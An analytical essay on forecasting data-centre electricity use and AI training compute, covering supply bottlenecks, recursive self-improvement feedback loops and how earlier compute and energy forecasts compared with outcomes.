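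The recent rise in data-centre electricity growth, from an average of 12% a year to 17% in 2025, may be entirely due to this effect. Suppose AI-focused and conventional sites had both been growing at their 2025 rates, 50% and 7%, since 2019. The total would then have grown 10% in 2021, 11% in 2022, 12.5% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, with an average of 11.4% over the five years to 2024. That is close to what the IEA reports. The rise in the total is therefore not enough to establish a trend break, although nobody has shown that both groups grew this steadily.

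The remedy is to project and test each part separately. The IEA's 2025 Base Case splits electricity use by equipment and projects growth of 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% for conventional ones until 2030. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh. These figures imply that they used roughly 65 to 70 TWh in 2024 and would use about 325 TWh in 2030. If they kept growing 30% a year until 2035, they alone would use about 1,200 TWh, as much as the Base Case projects for all data centres that year.

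The total's slowdown from 15% to 5% therefore implies a sharper slowdown in accelerated servers. Even if everything else in data centres stopped growing in 2030, accelerated servers could grow only about 12% a year after that. In practice, their growth would have to slow even more, because more servers need more cooling.

Splitting a total has drawbacks, since the parts have shorter records and less clear boundaries. AI-focused sites also contain conventional servers, so growth rates for the sites and for the accelerated servers inside them are not interchangeable.

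### Chip sales and the compute stock

The compute stock reacts slowly to a change in chip sales because it also includes chips from earlier years. If operators retire a fraction d of the stock each year and add new chips with computing power N, the stock S changes as follows:

S_t = (1 − d)S_(t−1) + N_t

The stock's growth factor is therefore 1 − d + N_t/S_(t−1). It depends on the ratio of this year's sales to last year's stock, not directly on how fast sales are growing.

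Suppose sales have tripled every year for a long time and no chips retire. The stock then triples every year too, and the latest year's sales make up two-thirds of it. The table's first two results columns show what happens to the stock if sales growth suddenly falls. In the last column, sales growth rises from 1.5× to 3× a year.

| Year after the change | Sales growth falls from 3× to 1.5× | Sales stop growing | Sales growth rises from 1.5× to 3× |
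|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00× | 1.67× | 2.00× |
| 2 | 1.75× | 1.40× | 2.50× |
| 3 | 1.64× | 1.29× | 2.80× |
| 4 | 1.59× | 1.22× | 2.93× |

When sales stop growing, the stock still rises 67% in the first year, so an analyst who looked only at the stock might miss that sales had stopped growing. Growth in the stock catches up with growth in sales sooner when sales accelerate, because new chips soon outnumber old ones.

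Retirements can end growth. If every chip lasts exactly five years and sales stay flat, the stock stops growing after five years, at 3.3 times its original size. From then on, all new chips replace retired ones.

If the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW, as Epoch AI estimates, their servers need roughly 22 GW without cooling and other overheads. In the Base Case, manufacturers would add about 75 GW of AI servers from 2026 to 2030. The total would then grow to 97 GW, or 4.4-fold, if operators kept every old server, and to 75 GW, or 3.4-fold, if they replaced all of them. The projected rise in electricity use at AI-focused sites is about 3.3-fold, close to the lower figure, so the Base Case seems to assume heavy replacement or lower use of each server.

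The equation also works in reverse, to find the sales that a projected stock requires. A moderate slowdown in the stock's growth can require a fall in sales. If a stock that has been tripling every year grows only 1.5× the next year, sales have to fall by a quarter.

Similarly, electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by about 46 TWh in 2025. The Base Case implies growth of 27% a year from 139 TWh, and at that constant rate use would rise by only 38 TWh in 2026. The yearly addition would shrink by almost a fifth in the middle of a boom. A gradual slowdown with the same average growth rate avoids that drop. Converting a projected stock or total into yearly additions makes such problems easy to see.

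### Shortages and lead times

Supply often arrives in steps. A new chip factory produces nothing for two years, then adds a lot of capacity within months. Until then, buyers compete for the output of existing factories, however much they are willing to pay.

Waiting times show which shortages money can relieve by 2030. The table gives the date each item would be ready if somebody ordered or applied for it at the end of 2026. The times for data centres and transmission lines come from the IEA's 2025 work, and the others from Spencer and Singh.

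| Item | Waiting time | Ready by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | about 2 years | 2028 |
| Data centre | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Transformer | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years | 2031 |
| Transmission line, advanced economies | 4–8 years | 2030–2034 |
| Grid connection, in many places | up to 5–10 years | 2031–2036 |

New turbine orders can have little effect on electricity supply in 2030 but a large one in 2035. The IEA reports that orders rose 70% in 2025. If manufacturers had previously been delivering turbines as fast as customers ordered them, and did not expand production, the 2025 orders would have lengthened the queue by about eight months. If they do expand production, the same orders will raise supply in the early 2030s.

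Developers can't easily escape the shortage by building their own gas plants, because those plants need turbines too. On-site plants also need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load they serve, because data centres need reliable power and their demand fluctuates.

The tightest constraint also changes from year to year. In 2025 it was packaging for high-end chips, and by early 2026 it was memory. Leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, so memory output has to grow about 60% a year just to keep the number of systems constant. Supply can also fall suddenly. Makers of advanced chips have no substitute for helium, and Qatar provided about a third of the world's supply until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its production in 2026.

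Spencer and Singh concluded in April 2026 that bottlenecks had made the more aggressive scenarios less likely in the near term, and that the Lift-Off Case now looked closer to the Base Case for the next few years. After 2030, they expect the physical constraints to ease and consider an even higher case possible, because energy-intensive uses of AI are spreading and companies are investing in new supply. A single growth rate from 2025 to 2035 can't show both slower growth in the next few years and possibly faster growth after 2030.

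If shortages kept the yearly addition to data-centre electricity use at the 2025 level of 70 TWh until the end of 2027, use would reach 625 TWh. Getting to 950 TWh by 2030 would then take additions of 108 TWh a year, or growth of 15% a year. If the shortages lasted another year, additions would have to be 128 TWh in each of the last two years, or growth of 17% a year. Shortages also make the reference rate less reliable, because growth during a shortage reflects how fast suppliers could deliver and may be a poor guide to growth once new factories open.

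Step changes in capacity matter most in small markets. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, and the very large projects alone total about ten times the region's installed capacity. Cancelling one of them could completely change the region's growth rate. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for 200 MW, so its growth during the pause is not a sound basis for projecting later growth.

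For the next two or three years, tracking individual projects is better than extrapolating a percentage. Anything that will operate by 2028 should already be under construction or close to it, and analysts can use satellite images to confirm whether work has begun. They can then count capacity by opening date and allow for delays. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid problems put around 20% of planned projects at risk of delay. If planned projects would double capacity in five years but a fifth of the new capacity opened after the deadline, total capacity would grow 12.5% a year instead of 14.9%.

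Local opposition is harder to allow for. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth an estimated $98 billion. A list of projects is also less complete for later years, since developers have not yet announced most of what they will open in 2032. For those years, orders for turbines and transformers and plans for chip factories are better evidence.

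### If AI speeds up its own supply

Past growth rates would be a poor guide to future ones if AI made its own inputs easier to produce. AI systems could design more efficient chips, plan data centres faster or control the robots that build them. Each improvement would add computing power that AI could use to make the next one.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, contrast exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. One simple version is

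r = r₀(X/X₀)^ε

where r₀ is the initial logarithmic growth rate and ε is the strength of the feedback. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If it is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula gives an infinite quantity after 1/(εr₀) years. With r₀ at 14% and ε at 0.5, the first three doublings take 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 years, and the formula breaks down after 14 years. The growth rate would set a new record every year, so the highest past rate would never be an upper limit.

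No physical quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth into an S-curve long before that point, but they say nobody knows when this would happen for automated AI research.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the change could come suddenly. It estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. This is an extreme case of mixed growth. Suppose humans contribute 100 units of research and increase that by 4% a year, while AI contributes one unit and increases it tenfold each year. Total research effort would grow 13% in the first year, 83% in the second and more than 400% in the third. A forecaster who looked only at the long record of growth below 5% would not have foreseen this.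 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to follow such a jump in research effort, and then rapid industrial expansion.

This argument is weakest where it adds the two kinds of work together, because that assumes AI can replace human researchers in every part of the job. If some parts still need people, experiments or construction, those parts limit the overall speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress in fields that depend on expensive or slow experiments. The same applies to building data centres. If a project takes one year to plan and three to build, planning ten times faster shortens it from 4 years to 3.1.

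### Evidence on the strength of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI research has already become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, stopped growing. In the loop it studies, better algorithms lead to more capable models, which make research on algorithms more effective. The loop is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers exceeds one.

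The first number is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes from each unit of growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the researchers set this number to 1. The second is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds around 6.5 points to a model's score. The third is the gain in research effort from each additional point, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

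Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that its models make them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which is well below the threshold and puts the strength of the whole loop at about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold for that strength to reach 1.

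The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain, the top of that range, would halve the loop's strength to 0.28. Research output also rises by less than the engineers' speed does, because research needs computing power as well as people.

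Other weaknesses could mean that 9% understates the current return. It is an average over 16 points, so, like an average growth rate, it can hide changes along the way. If the first eight points made engineers only 17% more productive in total and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the return over those last eight would already be at the threshold. The researchers think the return has been rising.

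The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues used growth of 3× a year but cite a wide range of estimates. The table shows the loop's strength for several of these estimates, keeping growth in research effort at 3× a year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain per point needed | Loop strength if productivity rose fourfold | Loop strength if it rose twofold |
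|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3× | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5× | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop would already be self-sustaining if the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the engineers' own estimate of their productivity were both right. All other combinations of estimates fall well short. The loop is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet, but the evidence doesn't rule out that it will be in the near future. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

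A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still push growth above its past rate if the loop strengthens. With a loop of strength k, an outside improvement of 1% leads to a further k%, then k²% and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k)%. The total is 1.4 times the original improvement when k is 0.28, and 2.3 times when k is 0.56. If k rose from 0.28 to 0.56, the same growth in staff and chips would eventually support algorithmic growth at least 1.6 times as fast. Past rates are therefore a reliable upper limit only if the strength of the feedback stays roughly constant.

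### What the loop means for chips and electricity

The calculation covers only algorithms. Better algorithms don't require more chips or power, and they could reduce the electricity needed for each task. But they could also make AI so useful that companies buy many more chips. Compute and electricity depend most on the economic loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to be slower, but leave measuring it to future work.

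The limited evidence cited suggests that the economic loop is weak across the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. The loop is stronger within AI companies, whose revenue is growing about threefold a year, but outside investors still pay for much of their spending. Historical growth in compute already includes any effect the loop has had so far.

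Hardware could also hold back the algorithmic loop. Some evidence suggests that many improvements in algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not increase capability until compute grows. If compute stopped growing, capability would stay at T². In such a world, limits on chips and power would also limit self-improvement, and testing compute projections against those limits would remain useful.

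An analyst can allow for self-reinforcing growth by re-estimating the feedback loop with each new generation of models, instead of treating the highest past rate as a ceiling. For physical supply, delivery times should show a change earlier than growth rates. If AI were speeding up the construction of factories, power stations and data centres, delivery times should fall before installed capacity rises. There is little sign of this yet. The IEA reported in 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and a year later Spencer and Singh found that supply chains for energy equipment had tightened further.

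## How earlier checks turned out

Several predictions made since 2015 are now old enough to compare with what happened. Two checks on training compute were right that a very fast trend had to end, but it ended for reasons other than the limits they used. Some electricity forecasts have been too high and others too low.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

In 2018, OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase and a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5× a year. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. Even if the final value were off by a factor of three, growth would still be between 9× and 14× a year.

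OpenAI gave no end date, but thought the trend could last several more years. The largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the researchers considered absolute limits far away. If compute grew tenfold a year and hardware became cheaper at its usual pace, the cost of a run would rise tenfold every 13 to 15 months. The gap in spending was large, but at that rate the cost would grow from $5 million to $1 trillion in five and a half to seven years.

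The trend had already ended when OpenAI published it. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 in 2020, less than one doubling in over two and a half years. The blog post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found about ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2015 and 2018, but less than one between 2018 and 2021.

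Growth then resumed at a slower rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 120 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time implied more than 500,000 times as much. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 4.2× a year, within the range of 4× to 5× a year that later analyses found.

### Carey's spending limits

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford OpenAI's trend. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that compute per experiment rose tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of an experiment grows at the difference between those two rates, so the number of years it takes to rise tenfold is

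1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/12) = 1.05, or 1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/4) = 1.28

Carey's own figures are 1.1 and 1.4 years, because a footnote uses 0.97 as tenfold increases per year instead of years per tenfold increase. Correcting this error brings the limits forward by less than a year.

| Ceiling for one experiment | Carey's estimate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, a large technology company's research budget | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
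| $200 billion, 1% of US economic output | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with new hardware that makes computing 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, until some time between 2022 and 2028. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional hearing that he expected it to continue for another five years. Carey called this a bold prediction, because by then the trend would be too expensive for private companies and, within about another year, for the government too. Carey also warned that the trend might stop before these limits, for example if AI research proved less useful than expected.

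The spending limits never became a constraint. GPT-3 probably cost about $5 million to train, which is less than Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and about 1/4,000 of the limit for a private company. That limit has also risen. Carey based it on what Amazon and Google spent on research in 2017, but leading technology companies planned $715 billion of capital spending for 2026. Most of that money pays for data centres that serve many purposes, so it can't be compared with the cost of one experiment, but it shows that a company's past research budget was a poor guide to how much it could raise.

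### When training would cost more than the US economy produces

Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used Google's cloud prices, at which one petaflop/s-day cost about $450 if the chips ran at full speed. OpenAI's trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would take just over a million petaflop/s-days to train, which would cost more than $450 million.

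If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, that cost would exceed the cost of the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) in May 2023, a year of the Apollo programme at its peak share of the economy ($450 billion) in October 2024, and US economic output in June 2026. Cheaper computing would delay the last date only to November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and suspected it already had.

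The prediction that the trend would break was correct. Had the trend continued, a training run in July 2025 would have used about 6 billion petaflop/s-days, roughly a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4 used.

They also tested the trend against chip supply. They estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres and that chips lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every such chip in the world for three years. The supply estimate was probably far too high, as they acknowledged, because it assumed that data centres took the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost much more than gaming chips. London Economics International later counted only 3.85 million data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel for 2023. But with growth of 11.5× a year, a ninefold error changes the date by only about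 eleven months, so the conclusion still holds.

The report's weaker part is its inference from the break. CSET's *AI and Compute* argued that future progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and advised policymakers to put talent ahead of computing power. But compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The calculation ruled out growth of 11.5× a year, but growth of 4.2× a year was also very fast and could last much longer. If training cost started at the report's low estimate of $1.65 million for GPT-3 and prices stayed constant, it would pass US economic output in about 2032 at 4.2× a year, rather than 2026. An analyst who finds that a trend can't continue should therefore repeat the calculation at slower rates before concluding that growth is nearly over.

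### Why growth slowed

Both checks predicted that growth would slow, but the evidence doesn't support their explanations. Lohn and Musser's reasons were cost, chip supply and the difficulty of making many chips work together.

When growth stalled, cost was far below the limits in both calculations, and chip use was far below supply. The CSET report estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters, far larger than any at the time, would have used 83,000 chips for a year. That was 0.2% of the report's figure for yearly supply, or about 2% of the later count for 2023.

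The third reason is more plausible for the years around 2020. Large models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them across several and pass results between chips. Megatron-Turing, a language model announced in October 2021, used 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that such models could spread over many more. This obstacle was temporary. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 faster chips, and by 2025 Colossus had 200,000.

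A better explanation is that most of the growth from 2012 to 2017 came from researchers starting to use hardware that companies could already buy in bulk. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. About four years later, an experiment by Google researchers, also on OpenAI's list, used 800 chips for 28 days. It took about 5,300 times as much compute, because it used 400 times as many chips, each 2.7 times as fast, for five times as long. Another 400-fold increase in the number of chips would have required 320,000 chips for one experiment by about 2020.

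The series also ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large training run. Using it as the endpoint raises the growth rate measured before it and lowers the rate measured after it.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later linked slower compute growth instead to weakening demand for the largest models, because they were expensive to train and run and brought diminishing returns. AI chip sales have grown since 2023, so a lasting lack of demand is unlikely, but developers may have had little reason to pay for larger models before ChatGPT showed that millions of people would use them.

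### Electricity forecasts that were too high

Forecasts of soaring electricity use by computers go back at least to 1999, when a *Forbes* article by Huber and Mills suggested that the internet and personal computers would use nearly half of US electricity within a decade. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, reports that their share was only a few per cent by the mid-2000s.

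The best-known later example is Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. They estimated that data centres handled 1,400 exabytes of internet traffic in 2010 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and used about 0.14 TWh for each exabyte, or roughly 196 TWh in total. They then projected each year's electricity use from the year before:

next year's use = this year's use × traffic growth factor × (1 − efficiency gain)

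Andrae and Edler assumed that traffic would grow by about a quarter each year, based on forecasts by the network company Cisco. They assumed that electricity per exabyte would fall by 5%, 10% or 15% a year until 2021, depending on the scenario. After that it would fall by 5% a year in all three scenarios, because they expected chip improvements to become harder.

The table shows what these assumptions imply. The 2018 figures are approximate because they are calculated as if traffic grew at its average rate for the whole twenty years.

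| Scenario | Traffic growth per year | Efficiency gain per year to 2021 | Use in 2018 | Use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 22% | 15% | 260 TWh | 1,140 TWh |
| Expected | 24% | 10% | 480 TWh | 2,970 TWh |
| Worst | 27% | 5% | 870 TWh | 7,950 TWh |

The worst case was 13% of the world's electricity in 2030. Andrae and Edler called it exorbitant but not totally unrealistic. They thought the most likely outcome for communication technology as a whole lay between the other two scenarios.

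*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) estimated that the world's data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, 6% more than in 2010. This figure comes from a model of installed equipment, not from electricity meters. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* describes a review of 258 published estimates that judged only two research groups, including Masanet's, to have credible global models.

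Neither the starting value nor growth in demand caused the error. Masanet and colleagues put electricity use in 2010 at 193 TWh, almost the same as Andrae and Edler's figure. The expected scenario has traffic rising between fivefold and sixfold by 2018, and Masanet and colleagues found that data centres' computing work rose more than sixfold.

The expected scenario underestimated efficiency gains. Demand grew 24% a year while electricity use rose only 6% in total, so electricity per unit of demand must have fallen about 19% a year, nearly twice as fast as the scenario assumed. This error had a large effect because electricity growth is the small difference between two large rates. With demand growing 24% a year, an annual efficiency gain of 10% leaves electricity growth of 12% a year, while a gain of 19% leaves less than 1%.

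Much of the gain came from using servers more fully. Data Center Knowledge attributes the slow growth to a shift from old data centres owned by banks, insurers and retailers to newer ones run by cloud companies. If a server draws 100 watts when idle and 300 at full load, five servers running at 10% of capacity draw 120 watts each, or 600 in total. One server running at 50% does the same work with 200 watts. Virtualisation, software that lets one server do the jobs of several, made this consolidation easy. Operators also improved cooling and bought servers that used less power when idle.

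These savings are also limited. A company can shut down its old servers only once, and no server can run above 100% utilization. Worldwide power usage effectiveness was 1.38 in 2025, so eliminating cooling and other overheads altogether would save no more than 28% of data-centre electricity. Extrapolating an efficiency gain of 19% a year was therefore no safer than extrapolating one of 10%.

Andrae has since lowered his predictions, according to Data Center Dynamics, but in 2021 people were still quoting the claim that computing and communications could take 8% or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. The best case for data centres, 1,140 TWh in 2030, may yet come close, as it is within about 20% of the IEA's latest figures of 950 to 1,000 TWh. If the IEA is right, that scenario will have been too high for 2018 but nearly correct for 2030, mainly because of AI servers that it did not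 consider.

### Electricity forecasts that were too low

Researchers who had seen efficiency gains cancel out rising demand made the opposite mistake. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014, and projected 73 TWh for 2020 if current trends continued, which is growth of 0.7% a year. Koomey, who co-wrote the study, presented the findings in the blog post *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* and noted that the largest data centres need fewer servers than small ones to provide the same services.

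The same laboratory's next assessment, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), put actual use at 76 TWh in 2018, already above the figure projected for 2020. Use also exceeded the earlier report's lower projections, which assumed further efficiency measures. The only higher projection was a hypothetical case that held efficiency at its 2010 level.

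The projection of 72 TWh for 2018 was only 5% too low because its starting level was too high and its growth rate too low, and these errors partly cancelled out. The 2024 report lowered the estimate for 2014 from 70 to about 60 TWh. Growth of 0.7% a year from 60 TWh would have led to only 62 TWh in 2018, 19% below the actual level. Checking only the final level would have made the growth assumption look much better than it was.

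The 2016 report made that assumption because it treated a period of flat electricity use as the trend. US data-centre electricity use had roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005 but barely grew from 2010 to 2016. In 2017, the number of servers began to rise again and AI servers became numerous enough to affect the total. Electricity use grew by an average of about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. A forecaster in 2016 could not have predicted the size of that change from total electricity use, because AI servers were still a tiny part of it.

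In the laboratory's next forecast, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, which implies growth of 13% to 27% a year.

The June 2026 update allows a first check. Smith and colleagues estimate 2024 use at 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier range. They also lowered their estimates for earlier years slightly, mainly because new data showed fewer AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024 and because they changed their assumptions about the power AI servers draw when answering users' requests. Their estimate of 14% growth in 2024 implies that use in 2023 was about 168 TWh, instead of 176.

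The new central projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the 2024 range. This only partly supports the earlier forecast, because both projections come from largely the same model. The required growth has risen. Reaching 464 TWh from 192 TWh in 2024 requires growth of 24.7% a year for four years. The bottom of the old range now requires 14.1% a year, and the top requires 31.8%.

| Level in 2028 | Growth needed from 176 TWh in 2023 | Growth needed from 192 TWh in 2024 |
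|---|---|---|
| 325 TWh (low) | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 464 TWh (2026 update) | 21.4% | 24.7% |
| 580 TWh (high) | 26.9% | 31.8% |

### Solar power

Assuming that growth will slow can lead to large errors, as it did for solar power. World solar capacity was about 40 GW at the end of 2010, after growing by roughly half each year for a decade. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of that year projected about 180 GW for 2024, which implied growth of only 11% a year. The world passed 180 GW in early 2015, at least nine years ahead of the projection. By the end of 2024, capacity was about ten times the projected amount, having grown by just over 30% a year since 2010.

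Looking at yearly additions would have exposed the problem immediately. The industry added about 17 GW in 2010, but the projected rise from 40 to 180 GW over fourteen years required only 10 GW a year. This implied that a booming industry would shrink and stay smaller for over a decade. Later editions raised the projections, but for years they still showed annual additions soon leveling off, while actual additions kept setting records.

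The projections were policy scenarios, but they misled readers who treated them as forecasts. Solar panels became much cheaper as factories made more of them, which created new demand even where subsidies fell. A model with fixed policy and slowly falling costs could not capture this.

Solar's growth slowed from about 50% a year before 2010 to 30% afterwards. Forecasters were wrong to assume a much sharper slowdown without identifying what would cause it. Data centres depend more than solar panels on grid connections and other equipment with long waiting times, so their growth may slow sooner. But a forecast that growth at AI-focused sites will halve needs as much evidence as a forecast that it will continue.

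### Where the errors came from

Some of these cases appear more than once in the table below because they contain more than one error.

| Source of error | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ceiling | Carey, 2018 | Growth broke when training runs still cost thousands of times less than the $20 billion private limit |
| Wrong ceiling | Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Neither US economic output nor the supply of chips caused the slowdown, and supply was probably about a ninth of the estimate |
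| Wrong starting value | Berkeley Lab, 2016 | The estimate for 2014 was 70 TWh, later revised to 60, which hid most of the error in the growth rate |
| Wrong starting value | Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | The estimate for 2023 was about 5% too high, according to the 2026 update |
| Wrong reference period | OpenAI, 2018 | The record covered a one-time move to large numbers of chips and ended on an unusually large run |
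| Wrong reference period | Berkeley Lab, 2016 | The flat years after 2010 became the expected trend |
| Changing growth | Andrae and Edler, 2015 | Efficiency improved about 19% a year up to 2018, not 5% to 15% |
| Changing growth | Berkeley Lab, 2016 | AI servers ended the period in which efficiency offset demand |
| Changing growth | IEA on solar power, 2010 | Growth slowed far less than the projection assumed |
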